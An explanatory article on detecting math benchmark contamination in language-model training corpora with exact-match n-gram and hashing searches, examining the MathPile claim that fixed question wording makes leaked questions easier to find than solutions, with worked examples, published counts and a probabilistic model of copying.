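# Why fixed wording makes math benchmark contamination easier to detect, and where it does not

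## What is benchmark contamination, and how does text matching look for it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure and compare language models. These models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks also appear. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items, in whole or in part, in the text used to train a model, called its training corpus. A model trained on a test question may answer it from memory, in which case its score overstates its ability. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) defines contamination in set notation as $D_{\text{train}} \cap D_{\text{test}} \neq \emptyset$, which means that the training data and the test data have something in common.

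Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced contaminated items to their sources. Some benchmarks had taken their questions from web pages, some online quizzes had copied from a benchmark, and some papers and blogs had quoted an item as an example.

The usual check for contamination is to search the training corpus for the benchmark's wording. The 2023 paper on MathPile, a corpus of mathematical text, suggested that such a search finds math questions more easily than their solutions because the wording of questions is more fixed. Whether this is right depends on what the search compares and what it counts as a match.

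### What an item contains, and what can leak

An item is one entry of a benchmark. In MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems that *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced, each item has a question, a step-by-step solution and a short final answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) prints a very short one:

> What is $\dbinom{n}{n}$ for any positive integer $n$?

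The symbol, read "n choose n", stands for the number of ways to pick n objects from a set of n, so the final answer is 1. The reference solution is the worked solution published with the problem. Here it might consist only of the factorial formula with the numbers filled in, $\frac{n!}{n!\,0!} = 1$.

The question can leak alone, as when a worksheet lists the problem without a key. It can also leak with its answer, either just the number 1 or the whole reference solution, or with a different solution, such as a forum reply explaining that there is only one way to take everything. A model can learn the answer just as well from the forum reply, but a search for the text of the reference solution would miss it.

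A leak usually inflates a score more when it includes the answers. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on a clean corpus, on the same corpus plus the test inputs, and on the corpus plus inputs, prompts and correct answers. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the score rose from 9.07 to 9.78 with the inputs alone and to 11.45 when the prompts and answers were included. But on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, the inputs alone helped more. The models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and none of the four benchmarks was a dedicated math test, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about competition problems.

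Both kinds of leak are common in web text. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the items their search flagged across 24 benchmarks. In one large web corpus, DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the flagged items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format and 10.9% appeared without any answer. In a crawl from January 2025, the figures were 58% and 30.2%. The model sorted items by whether the correct answer was present, so these figures don't distinguish reference solutions from solutions written by others.

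### An exact-match search, step by step

An exact-match search flags an item when a set stretch of its text occurs identically in the training corpus. The stretch may be a line, a number of characters, or an n-gram, which is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments into which a model splits text). One match between an item and a training document is a hit. With n = 3, the search for the problem above goes like this:

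1. Normalise the text, so that trivial differences do not count. Here that means lowercasing everything and deleting punctuation. In the benchmark's file the question is `What is $\dbinom{n}{n}$ for any positive integer $n$?`, where `\dbinom` is the typesetting command for the symbol. It becomes `what is dbinomnn for any positive integer n`, eight words.
2. Cut it into overlapping windows of three words. Eight words give six windows: "what is dbinomnn", "is dbinomnn for", "dbinomnn for any", "for any positive", "any positive integer", "positive integer n".
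3. Hash each window. A hash function turns a piece of text into a number, and identical pieces always give the same number. Comparing numbers is much faster than comparing text.
4. Look the numbers up among the hashes of the training corpus, whose text has gone through the same three steps.
5. Apply a threshold. The search flags the item if enough of its windows turn up.

Here is the outcome for four invented web pages.

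| Text on the page | Windows found | Does it contain the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| `Problem 4. What is $\dbinom{n}{n}$ for any positive integer $n$?` | 6 of 6 | yes |
| `For any positive integer $n$, what is $\dbinom{n}{n}$?` | 4 of 6 | yes, reordered |
| `What is $\binom{n}{n}$ for any positive integer $n$?` | 3 of 6 | yes, with another typesetting command |
| `The formula holds for any positive integer $n$.` | 3 of 6 | no |

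The first page contains a verbatim copy, which repeats the item's wording apart from trivial formatting. A human reader would say the third page does too, because `\binom` and `\dbinom` print the same symbol at different sizes. The second page contains a mildly reworded copy. A reworded copy states the same problem in other words, notation or language (papers also call it a "rephrased sample" or "semantic duplicate"). A threshold of 60% flags the first two pages but not the third. Lowering it to 50% flags the third page, but also the fourth, which is unrelated to the problem.

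Real tools follow the same steps with more care at each. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a search that also deletes common words such as "the", filters out exam instructions and other boilerplate, and then hashes runs of 13 words. The lookup often runs in the opposite direction, because a benchmark is so much smaller than a corpus. The search tool in *Olmo 3* (2025) stores the benchmark's n-grams in an inverted index, a table that leads from each n-gram to the items containing it, and then passes the training documents over that table. When an n-gram matches, the tool reads on to the left and right, tolerating some misses, and scores the stretch it has found:

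$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in U_t \cap U_e} \mathrm{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y \in U_e} \mathrm{idf}(y)}$$

Here $U_e$ is the set of n-grams in the item's question, $U_t$ is the set in the training text, and idf is a weight that is larger for rarer n-grams. In the example, "for any positive" would get a small weight and "what is dbinomnn" a large one, so the second page would score well above the fourth. The third page's score would not change. The tool then adds a smaller score for the answer if it appears near the question, and requires a closer match for short items than for long ones.

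### The main variants

An older rule that still shapes how people talk about contamination comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper treated a benchmark item as potentially leaked if it shared any run of 13 words with a training document, or, for items shorter than that, if the whole item matched. For the detailed analysis, the team set the length separately for each benchmark, usually between 8 and 13 words. They accepted many false alarms because they wanted to be sure that the remaining items were clean. The rule flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks, but in every overlap the team inspected, the training data contained the source passage and not the questions and answers.

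*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a character-based rule. OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols, drew three random 50-character substrings from each item, and flagged the item if any of them appeared in the training data. For items shorter than 50 characters, it searched for the whole item. The check used the question or its context but not the answer, and according to the report, it could both miss contaminated items and flag clean ones. The "n choose n" problem has 8 words and 36 characters after normalisation, so under either rule only a match of the entire question would count.

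Whole-line matching, the kind of rule behind the MathPile suggestion, flags an item when one of its complete lines is identical to a complete line of a training document. It would miss the first page in the table, because "Problem 4." is on the same line as the question. Searching for the line or sentence anywhere inside a document avoids this dependence on layout. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) uses a sentence-level search of this sort, designed to miss as little as possible.

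The remaining variant measures the share of an item's windows that match, as in the worked example. Xu and colleagues take a 50-character window starting at each successive word of the item and compute

$$\eta = \frac{\text{windows found at least once in the corpus}}{\text{all windows of the item}}.$$

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or higher. The matching windows can come from different documents, so stock phrases scattered over many pages can raise η. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule that avoids this by counting matches within one document at a time. The developers delete a training document if it contains at least 30% of an item's distinct 13-token runs. They chose those numbers after testing how many leaks the rule missed and how many uncontaminated documents it flagged.

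Text matching can find only identical strings, whatever the window or threshold. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a search with 8-token windows against 208 benchmarks and states that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

### Recall, precision and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of a benchmark's items that are contaminated, whether or not any check finds them. Recall is the share of contaminated items that a check finds. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly contaminated. A contamination study usually reports the hit rate, which is the share of all items that the check flagged, not any of these three. The counts below are invented.

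| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly contaminated | 50 | 200 |
| Flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged and truly contaminated | 45 | 45 |
| Hit rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 22.5% |
| Prevalence | 5% | 20% |

The two benchmarks would look the same in a published report, yet B has four times as many leaked items. A low hit rate may mean that there are few leaks or that the search is poor at finding them. The quantities are tied together by

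$$\text{hit rate} \times \text{precision} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{recall},$$

since both sides equal the share of items that are flagged and truly contaminated (4.5% in each column). Anyone who wants the prevalence therefore needs the recall as well.

Precision is easier to estimate than recall, because someone can read the flagged items. Using a language model as the judge, Xu and colleagues estimated that 1% to 3% of dirty items were false alarms, depending on the corpus. These came from very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a page of unrelated dialogue. Recall depends on the items that the search did not flag, so measuring it requires either deliberately planted copies or a second, better search. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) reports that an exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark items, and that a search that also accepts similar wording found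 36 more. If all 36 are real leaks, the exact search had a recall of at most 90%, since both searches may have missed others.

Some developers now check for contamination in two steps. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the team first ran a loose search to catch as many real matches as possible, then had a language model judge each candidate pair to remove the false ones. This process removed about 0.09% of the samples in the data for the later stages of training. Those samples matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks, so a very small share of the training data can match a much larger share of the benchmark questions.

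### Who can run such a search

Text matching requires access to the training corpus. Developers can search their own, but outsiders can do so only if it has been published, and few developers have done that. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the leading models of 30 developers, counting only models with results published before September 2024. Four had openly licensed training data. Five more had some published account of their overlap with test sets, but readers could not verify it.

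For the rest, an outsider can search public web crawls as a stand-in, as Xu and colleagues did. A match proves that the item was available to anyone collecting training text, but not that a particular developer collected it. The alternative is to test the model itself, for instance by partial-prompt completion, which means giving it the first part of a question and checking whether it reproduces the remainder.

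## Where does the claim about mathematics come from, and what does it compare?

The claim comes from a passing sentence in the MathPile paper. MathPile is a corpus of about 9.5 billion tokens that its developers gathered from research papers, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, textbooks, Wikipedia, the proof collection ProofWiki, and a web crawl. They searched it for benchmark items before releasing it, because a leak does lasting damage once someone has trained a model on it. In Section 3.4, which describes this search, they write that questions are easier to detect in training data than solutions, because questions have a "more fixed nature" and solutions often involve "diverse reasoning steps".

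The sentence compares a math question with its own solution. It does not compare math with history questions, news articles or any other kind of prose. It opens with "Intuitively", and the paper reports no experiment that tests it.

### How the search worked

The team checked six benchmarks, combining text from them into a single pool. They took both the questions and the answers from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They took only the questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks: the science and mathematics part of MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and three sets of math questions (AGIEval-SAT-MATH, MathQA and AQuA).

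They then split every document in the corpus into lines and hashed each line with MD5, a standard hash function. They stored the first 64 bits of each hash with its line, and did the same for the pooled benchmark text. They counted a benchmark line as contamination if its hash and text both matched those of a line in the corpus. Comparing the text prevents false matches in the rare case where two different lines have the same hash.

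The team ran the same search on OpenWebMath, another corpus of mathematical web pages. It produced these counts:

| Corpus | Matches with MATH | Matches with MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|
| MathPile | 23 | 2 |
| OpenWebMath | 195 | 65 |

The other four benchmarks had no matches in MathPile. Most of the matching lines came from Stack Exchange, textbooks and the web crawl. Some were in books of problems from the AMC, an American school competition that also supplied questions to MATH. The team deleted every match it found in MathPile.

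Many of the OpenWebMath matches were repeats of the same question, so the 195 matches cover fewer than 195 distinct questions. The authors call all four figures minimum counts because the search may have missed other copies. They say their results agree with an earlier search by the developers of Llemma, an open language model for mathematics.

According to the paper, the questions in MathPile had no accompanying answers. The solutions from MATH were in the pool too, but only questions turned up. This supports the claim only if the pages contained solutions in different words, which the search would have missed. The pages may instead have contained no solutions at all, as when a student posts a competition problem on Stack Exchange because they can't solve it. In that case, the result has nothing to do with how fixed the wording is, and the counts don't show which happened.

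### What a whole-line match misses

Section 3.4 does not mention normalising lines before hashing, and changing one character in a line changes its MD5 hash. The search can therefore miss a page that repeats a question word for word. The table below compares a whole-line match with the previous section's search for three-word windows, using the "n choose n" question, which fills one line in the benchmark's file.

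| Change on the page | Whole-line match? | Three-word windows found |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 6 of 6 |
| A line break after "for any" | no | 6 of 6 |
| "Problem 4." in front of the question | no | 6 of 6 |
| `\(` and `\)` around the formulas instead of dollar signs | no | 6 of 6 |

The wording is the same in every row. Fixed wording helps a whole-line search only if the layout and typesetting are fixed too, and on the web they often aren't. The MathPile team had to replace a program that converted web pages to plain text because it garbled formulas written in LaTeX, the language used to typeset most mathematics. A question with a garbled formula would not match the clean version in a benchmark, even if the original page had copied the question exactly.

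The rule can also flag too much, because one matching line is enough. If a benchmark question ends with "Find the value of $x$." on a line of its own, any worksheet with that line will match.

To remove duplicate documents from the corpus, the same team used MinHash, a looser method that estimates how many five-word runs two documents share and so tolerates small edits. Because it compares whole documents, it would be no use for finding one competition problem inside a textbook. Loose matching can also mislead in mathematics, where two texts can be almost identical and still state different things. MinHash found many near-duplicates in ProofWiki, but these proved to be distinct lemmas, proofs or definitions, and the team kept them.

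Some later projects still use hashing but no longer compare line by line. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its developers also compare MD5 hashes, but they hash the whole problem statement after lowercasing it, collapsing spaces, removing punctuation and writing numbers in a standard form. This would find a match despite the line break and the changed formula delimiters in the table, but not despite the added "Problem 4." unless someone removed it first. They also check for shared runs of ten words and for statements with a similar meaning.

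### Three versions of the claim

The idea that math is easier to check can mean at least three different things:

- Version A: Math questions are easier to match than their solutions.
- Version B: Math questions are easier to match than open-ended text in general.
- Version C: Exact-match search is therefore reliable for math benchmarks.

Only version A is in the MathPile paper. Version B changes the comparison from solutions to everything else people write, and version C judges whether the method is good enough instead of making a comparison. Version A can be true even if version C is false. If a search found 60% of leaked questions and 30% of leaked solutions, it would find questions at twice the rate of solutions but still miss 40% of the leaked questions.

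### Evidence for and against version A

The closest later parallel to the MathPile sentence is in *Olmo 3*. According to the documentation of its search tool, knowledge benchmarks often have short answers, while reasoning benchmarks often have longer ones, with many more possible token sequences. By default, the question makes up 75% of an item's score and the answer 25%.

These weights apply to every subject, however, and they change when the question is short. If a question has fewer than 20 distinct n-grams, the tool multiplies its weight by

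$$C_q = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{N_q}{20},$$

where $N_q$ is the number of distinct n-grams, and moves the lost weight to the answer. With the six three-word windows of the "n choose n" question, $C_q$ is 0.65 and the question's weight falls from 75% to about 49%. So the answer can count for as much as the question when the question is too short to be distinctive, even if its wording never varies.

Other developers search only for the problems, not their solutions. For *Step-KTO* (2025), a method of training models on mathematical reasoning, the team normalised the test questions and looked for exact matches among the training prompts. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) describes a check that removes the proof from each Lean theorem and compares only the statement. For problems in ordinary language, the complete normalised statement must match, with at least 12 content tokens. The developers found 29 overlapping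 problems among 2,137 (1.36%), not counting approximate matches, which they set aside for manual review.

These choices make sense if version A is true, but they are not evidence for it, because a search that leaves out solutions can't show that solutions are harder to find. *MegaMath* (2025), which describes a later and much larger math corpus, instead joins each problem to its solution and searches for exact matches of 13-grams from the combined text. If a single shared run is enough to flag an item, adding the solution can create new matches but can't remove any. Even someone who believes that solutions are harder to match therefore has no reason to leave them out, unless they produce too many false alarms.

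Searching for shared text in math solutions can produce many false matches. *Augmenting Math Word Problems via Iterative Question Composing* (2024) reports a search for 30-grams from the MATH test solutions in a set of synthetic training solutions. The team read all 44 matches and found that 43 were intermediate steps from similar but different problems. Only one involved an actual test question, a precision of about 2%, even though 30-grams are more than twice as long as the usual 13-grams. The figure may not hold for solutions written by people. Still, it suggests that solutions are less "diverse" than they might seem, since two people may solve a problem differently but still use many of the same stock phrases and standard algebra steps.

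A proper test of version A would start from pages known to contain both a problem and a worked solution, search for each with the same rule, and separate copies of the reference solution from solutions that someone else wrote. Suppose 100 pages contain a problem and a solution, and 40 of the solutions are copies of the reference. A search for the questions finds 80 of the 100. A search for the reference solutions finds 36 of the 40 copies and none of the other 60 solutions. Questions have the higher detection rate over all 100 pages, at 80% against 36%, but solutions have the higher rate, at 90%, when only actual copies are counted.

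The MathPile sentence makes most sense as a claim about all pages, because the diversity it describes comes from different people solving the same problem. Someone who pastes a whole item into a blog post copies the solution as exactly as the question. Version A would be hard to defend if questions had no advantage over solutions even when every page with a solution counted, or if question matches were so often false alarms that the advantage disappeared.

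Existing labels for leaks are a little too coarse for a test on worked solutions. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, instructs a language model that judges possible leaks to distinguish sources that contain the question and the correct answer from those that contain only the question. A test on worked solutions would need one more category, for pages that reach the correct answer by a different route.

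### Evidence for and against version B

None of the later decontamination procedures above is based on a comparison between mathematics and ordinary prose. *Pythagoras-Prover* comes closest, in a remark about formal code. It searches for shared runs of ten words in ordinary language but only five tokens in Lean, and explains the shorter window by the "lower lexical entropy" of formal code, meaning that its next word is easier to predict. The remark links fixed wording to the design of a search, but doesn't show that the search works better. Predictable text also makes unrelated statements more likely to share a run of five tokens.

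At least one paper, *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024), leans the other way. It treats mathematics as a difficult case and argues that, for such complex data, n-gram searches are "not always sufficient" to ensure that a training set is clean. It offers this as a criticism of current practice and gives no measurements, so the argument provides about as much evidence as the MathPile authors' intuition.

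The MathPile counts can't show whether contamination is easier to detect in math than in other subjects, because every benchmark in that search was about mathematics or science and both corpora were mathematical. Adding a history benchmark and comparing the number of matches wouldn't be enough either, because a higher hit rate for math might only mean that more math questions had leaked.

The comparison has to use known copies. A researcher could collect or plant copies of questions from several subjects, edited the way people really edit them, and run one search over all of them. Under version B, recall should be higher for the math questions without a loss of precision. Equal or lower recall, which could happen if formulas survive copying less well than sentences do, would show that version B is false.

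The comparison also depends on what "open-ended text" means. A history question in a benchmark has fixed wording too, and people can copy it just as they copy a math question. Comparing math questions with essays or chat replies would confuse a difference between subjects with the difference between questions and answers, which version A already covers.

### Evidence for and against version C

Exact-match search is reliable only if it finds nearly all the leaked items, in whatever form they leaked. Tests with planted verbatim copies show only whether it finds verbatim leaks. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level problems, reports that its search recovered all 71 planted copies but doesn't detect paraphrases or translations.

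Some months before the MathPile paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) warned that people can post rephrased MATH problems that string matching would have trouble detecting. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that its training data contained Chinese translations of problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Some of them ask for a different quantity, such as the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. These translations share almost no n-grams with the benchmark, but a model can still learn the answers from them.

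A few such cases show that exact matching misses some leaked problems, but not how many. Finding that out requires an estimate of the share of leaked math problems that exist only in reworded form. If the share is tiny, exact-match search may be good enough for most purposes. If it is large, a math benchmark could have no exact matches and still be badly contaminated, even if versions A and B are both true.

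## Why should fixed wording make copying easier to find?

The MathPile paper gives its reason in half a sentence. Written out in full, the reasoning has three premises:

1. A problem from a contest or textbook has an official text, and people who pass the problem on paste that text whole.
2. A small change in wording can change the answer, so they have a reason to leave the wording alone.
3. People who write out a solution choose their own steps and words, so solutions differ from page to page.

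An exact-match search works only if some stretch of text is copied unchanged. If the three premises are true, a leaked question will usually contain such a stretch, but a leaked solution often won't. The premises are about what people do when they post mathematics, so a researcher could check them.

### Do people paste problems whole?

Everyone who discusses a problem from a printed contest starts from the same words, and pasting them is less work than retyping them. People also copy their own questions. *MATHPILE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 144 duplicate questions in its Stack Exchange data, which users had posted on more than one forum to get more attention. The duplicate search tolerated small edits, so some of these pairs may not be identical.

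Benchmark problems also provide some evidence. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open language model, for 25 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem. Of the 219 problems long enough for this test, 77 had a match. A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so these problems had reached the corpus with at least 25 consecutive words intact. But most of the matches were in specialised math data, not general web text, and some may come from datasets that included the benchmark's source files, without anyone pasting in the problems.

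A search like this finds only the copies that people didn't reword. A fair test would locate the pages without matching the problem's wording. Forum threads often give the contest, year and problem number in the title, so a researcher could collect threads by title and count how many keep the official text.

### Do small changes matter?

Small changes to a math problem's wording can change its answer. "How many positive integers less than 100 are multiples of 5?" has the answer 19, but changing "less than" to "up to" makes it 20. A student who posts a problem because they can't solve it may not know which words matter, so the safest choice is to keep them all.

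Many other changes are harmless, such as replacing "How many" with "Find the number of", renaming a variable or using different notation (a later section covers how often this happens). The premise gives people a reason to be careful, but someone who understands the problem can still reword it carefully.

Fixed wording can also make the search harder, because two different problems can have almost the same text, like the near-identical lemmas in ProofWiki. This happens, for example, when a teacher changes one number to make a new exercise. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) notes that a significant proportion of the problems in some training sets, including the training half of MATH, closely resemble test problems in concept or structure. The developers removed such problems from their training data. It is debatable whether these problems count as leaks, since a student who practises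 on last year's exam also sees similar problems.

### How many ways are there to write a solution?

If a solution has k steps and each step can be phrased in b ways, the whole solution has $b^k$ versions. Five steps with four phrasings each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ versions. If writers chose among them at random, a forum solution would match the reference solution from start to finish about 0.1% of the time.

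But a search can match part of a solution. If each step is long enough to fill a search window, a single identical step produces a match, and the chance of at least one is $1 - (3/4)^5$, or about 76%. If a window covers two steps, two neighbouring steps must be identical, and the chance falls to about 20%. Solutions are therefore much easier to match than $b^k$ suggests. These matches would be false alarms, because the two writers chose the same words independently. This fits the previous section's 30-gram search of solutions, in which nearly every match was a false alarm.

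Questions can vary in the same way. "What is $\dbinom{n}{n}$ for any positive integer $n$?" could also be written as "In how many ways can you choose all n objects from a set of n?" Each clause of a long question can be phrased in several ways, so the whole question also has thousands of possible versions. But people who post a question rarely reword it, because they already have a text to paste. The third premise therefore adds little to the argument without the first.

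### A simple model of copying

Suppose someone copies a question of L tokens onto a web page and changes each token independently with probability p. Each token therefore stays the same with probability s = 1 − p. The search reports a hit if at least n tokens in a row are unchanged. This model is an illustration, and its values of p are not measurements.

Let F(m) be the chance that the first m tokens contain such a run. Then

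$$F(m) = 0 \ \text{ for } m < n, \qquad F(n) = s^n,$$

$$F(m) = F(m-1) + \bigl(1 - F(m-n-1)\bigr)\,p\,s^n \ \text{ for } m > n.$$

A text shorter than n tokens can't contain a run of n unchanged tokens. A text of exactly n tokens contains one only if every token is unchanged, which has probability $s^n$. In a longer text of m tokens, a run may already appear in the first m − 1 tokens, which has probability F(m − 1), or the first run may end at token m. For the first run to end there, the last n tokens must be unchanged ($s^n$), the token just before them must be changed (p), and the m − n − 1 tokens before that must contain no run ($1 - F(m-n-1)$). The chance of a hit for the whole question is F(L).

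*A note on the closed-form solution for the longest head run problem* (Malinovsky, 2020) traces this problem to Abraham de Moivre, who in 1738 calculated the chance of three heads in a row somewhere in ten coin tosses. The formula gives his answer, 65/128.

For a question of 40 tokens, the chance of a hit is:

| Run needed (n) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
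| 5 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| 8 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 13 | >0.999 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.02 | <0.001 |
| 40 (whole question) | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.01 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

A search for the usual 13-token run almost always finds a pasted question with an occasional error (probability 0.9996 at p = 0.01) but usually misses a thorough rewording (probability 0.09 at p = 0.3). If questions have a low p and solutions a high one, these figures illustrate the intuition behind the MathPile sentence.

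The choice of n matters about as much as p. At p = 0.3, a 5-token search finds 94% of the copies, while at p = 0.05 a search for the whole question finds 13%. This is because a text of L tokens contains L/n non-overlapping runs of n tokens, rounded down, and someone has to change at least one token in each run to hide the copy. For a 40-token question, that takes at least five changes when n = 8 and three when n = 13, but one change near the middle is enough when n = 25.

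Longer texts are also more likely to produce a hit because they have more places where a run can survive. At p = 0.3 and n = 13, the chance of a hit is 9% for a 40-token text and about 44% for a 200-token text. A long solution could therefore produce more hits than a short question even if people changed both equally.

All of this assumes that one surviving run is enough. Rules that measure how much of the item matches can disagree about the same copy. Suppose someone changes only the 20th token of a 40-token question. That token lies in 13 of the 28 13-token windows, so 54% of the windows survive. Jiang and colleagues describe two other rules, from the reports on Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 2. Under PaLM's rule, an item counted as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. In this example 25 of 33 do, or 76%, so the item would count. A second change well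 away from the first would bring the share down to 52%. Llama 2's rule measured the share of tokens that belong to a shared run of more than 10 tokens. Every token except the changed one does, so the copy is 97.5% contaminated.

### Where independence fails

The model's overlapping windows are not independent, and the formula accounts for this. If they were independent, the chance of a hit at p = 0.3 would be $1 - (1 - s^{13})^{28}$, or 24% instead of 9%. Geneticists face the same issue when they look for short stretches of DNA that have survived mutation. *Theory of local k-mer selection with applications to long-read alignment* points out that if one position lies in a surviving stretch, the next position probably does too.

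The model assumes that changes to different tokens are independent, which is not how people edit. Suppose a student rewrites the first 12 tokens of a 40-token problem and pastes the other 28. The share of changed tokens is 0.3, for which the model gives a 9% chance of a hit, but a hit is certain because 28 tokens in a row are unchanged.

Renaming a variable can spread changes throughout a problem, since every occurrence changes. If the variable is at tokens 13, 26 and 39, no run of 13 unchanged tokens survives and the search will miss the copy. For the same share of changed tokens, the model would give an 89% chance of a hit. A program that garbles every formula on a page has a similar effect. Malinovsky mentions versions of the run problem in which each trial depends on the one before. These would suit clustered edits better, but not a renamed variable.

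People also add and delete words. An added word changes none of the original tokens, but it breaks every window that spans the insertion point. *Estimation of substitution and indel rates via k-mer statistics*, another genetics paper, uses a model with separate probabilities for replacing and deleting a letter, and a random number of added letters after each position. The same approach would work for words, but it would require more parameters that no one has measured for math problems.

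Independence can also fail between pages. If ten people independently retell a problem at p = 0.3, the chance that at least one page produces a hit is about 60%. If nine of them copy the tenth, all the pages contain the same changes and the chance is only 9%, the same as for a single page. One hit is enough to show that an item leaked, but a developer who wants to clean a corpus has to find all ten pages.

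### Stable wording is not always distinctive

The argument so far is about stability, or whether the wording survives copying. For a match to be useful, the wording must also be distinctive, appearing only in copies of that item. People call both kinds of text "fixed", so the two properties are easy to confuse.

Many MATH problems end with "Express your answer as a common fraction". Anand counted this phrase 6,519 times in the OLMo 2 corpus. Because its wording never varies, a search with 7-word windows would match thousands of pages to any benchmark question that ends with it. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to delete repeated passages from MathPile. Their method kept removing common phrases such as "Questions:", so they abandoned it.

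Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how often text outside a training set shares wording with it. They calculated what share of the 7-word runs in documents held out from the Pile, a large public training corpus, also occurred in the training part. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia but 72.8% for DM Mathematics, a collection of synthetic exercises. These exercises have such a fixed form that a short match between them is weak evidence of copying. Competition problems are more varied, so their overlap would probably be lower.

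The more formulaic the wording, the longer a matching run has to be to make a chance match unlikely. For a rough calculation, suppose that at each point in a text there are c equally likely next tokens. A given run of n tokens then turns up by chance about $N / c^n$ times in a corpus of N tokens. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, with n = 13 and c = 10, the expected number of chance matches is 0.1. With c = 4, for more formulaic text, it is about 15,000, and the search would need runs of 22 tokens to get back below 0.1. Real text is not this uniform, but it follows the same pattern.

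The obvious remedy is a larger n. *K2-Horizon* raised the window for questions in the *Olmo 3* search tool from the default of 5 tokens to 8 for this reason. *Tmax* (2026), on agents that operate a computer's command line, uses 13 and notes that larger values give fewer spurious matches. *MidTool* (2026), which presents a training set for teaching models to use software tools, instead lowered the *Olmo 3* tool's length threshold to cover short benchmark items. The search flagged fewer than 20 candidates, and inspection showed that all were false alarms from generic programming documentation.

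But a question shorter than n tokens can't produce an n-token match, even if people copy it exactly. Of the 500 problems in MATH-500, Anand could take a 15-word run from only 346 and a 25-word run from only 219, so a 25-word search can't detect copies of the other 281. *ResearchMath-14K* rightly recorded such problems as impossible to evaluate instead of counting them as clean. Of the 1,097 benchmark problems it checked, 19 were too short for 14-word runs and 51 for 18-word runs.

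To avoid false alarms from "short or generic statements", the *daVinci-Prover* developers automatically confirm a token-level match between Lean theorems only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. The *Olmo 3* tool penalizes short items but exempts perfect matches, so it can still find a short question copied exactly. It also does not start comparisons from the most common n-grams, which rarely lead to a real leak.

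Another option is to keep n moderate and add a second condition. The Qwen2.5-Math developers required a shared 13-gram and a longest common subsequence ratio above 0.6. A common subsequence is a series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Their report says the extra condition reduces false negatives, particularly for common mathematical expressions, but adding a requirement can only shrink the set of flagged samples, so it can reduce false positives but not false negatives.

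Genetics has the same trade-off. *DREAM-Stellar*, a paper on a DNA comparison program, explains that long runs of letters identify a region uniquely, while short ones are more likely to survive edits. Some programs use patterns with gaps, which require a match at certain positions and ignore the ones between. A gapped window could find a math problem even after someone had changed a number in the middle, but it would also match the teacher's variant with a different answer.

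Questions should also be easier to find than answers because they are more distinctive, a reason that doesn't depend on fixed wording. Xu and colleagues observe that questions are usually longer than answers and contain enough context to identify the item, whereas an answer may be just a number or a multiple-choice option. Searching for the answer "1" would be pointless, even though its wording is fixed. This applies only to short final answers, since worked solutions are often longer than the question.

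### Two kinds of open-ended text

The phrase "open-ended text" covers two kinds of writing, and the argument applies to them differently.

One comparison is with freely written answers, such as essays, advice, chat replies and explanations. Two people who answer the same question this way aren't copying a common text, so the token-change model doesn't apply. The argument that copying is easier to find in math questions is strong here, as it is in the comparison with worked solutions.

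The other kind is quoted passages, such as encyclopedia paragraphs, news reports, speeches and the texts in reading-comprehension tests. These have an official wording, and people paste them whole. They are often longer than a math problem, so there are more places where an unbroken run of words could match. They sometimes exist in several versions, but someone who pastes a paragraph keeps the wording of the version they saw. Wang and colleagues, for example, found 83,716 duplicates in their Wikipedia data, largely because they had collected old versions of the same articles. By the same argument, such a passage is as easy to find as a math problem, and perhaps easier, since it has no formulas to garble.

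When a benchmark item quotes a passage, a match may show only that the training data contains the source article, as the GPT-3 team found with reading-comprehension items. The *Olmo 3* tool allows for this by giving the passage only 10% of an item's score, against 70% for the question and 20% for the answer. A math problem usually has no separate source passage, so a distinctive match with its text is a match with the question itself. This makes matches easier to interpret, though it doesn't make them easier to find.

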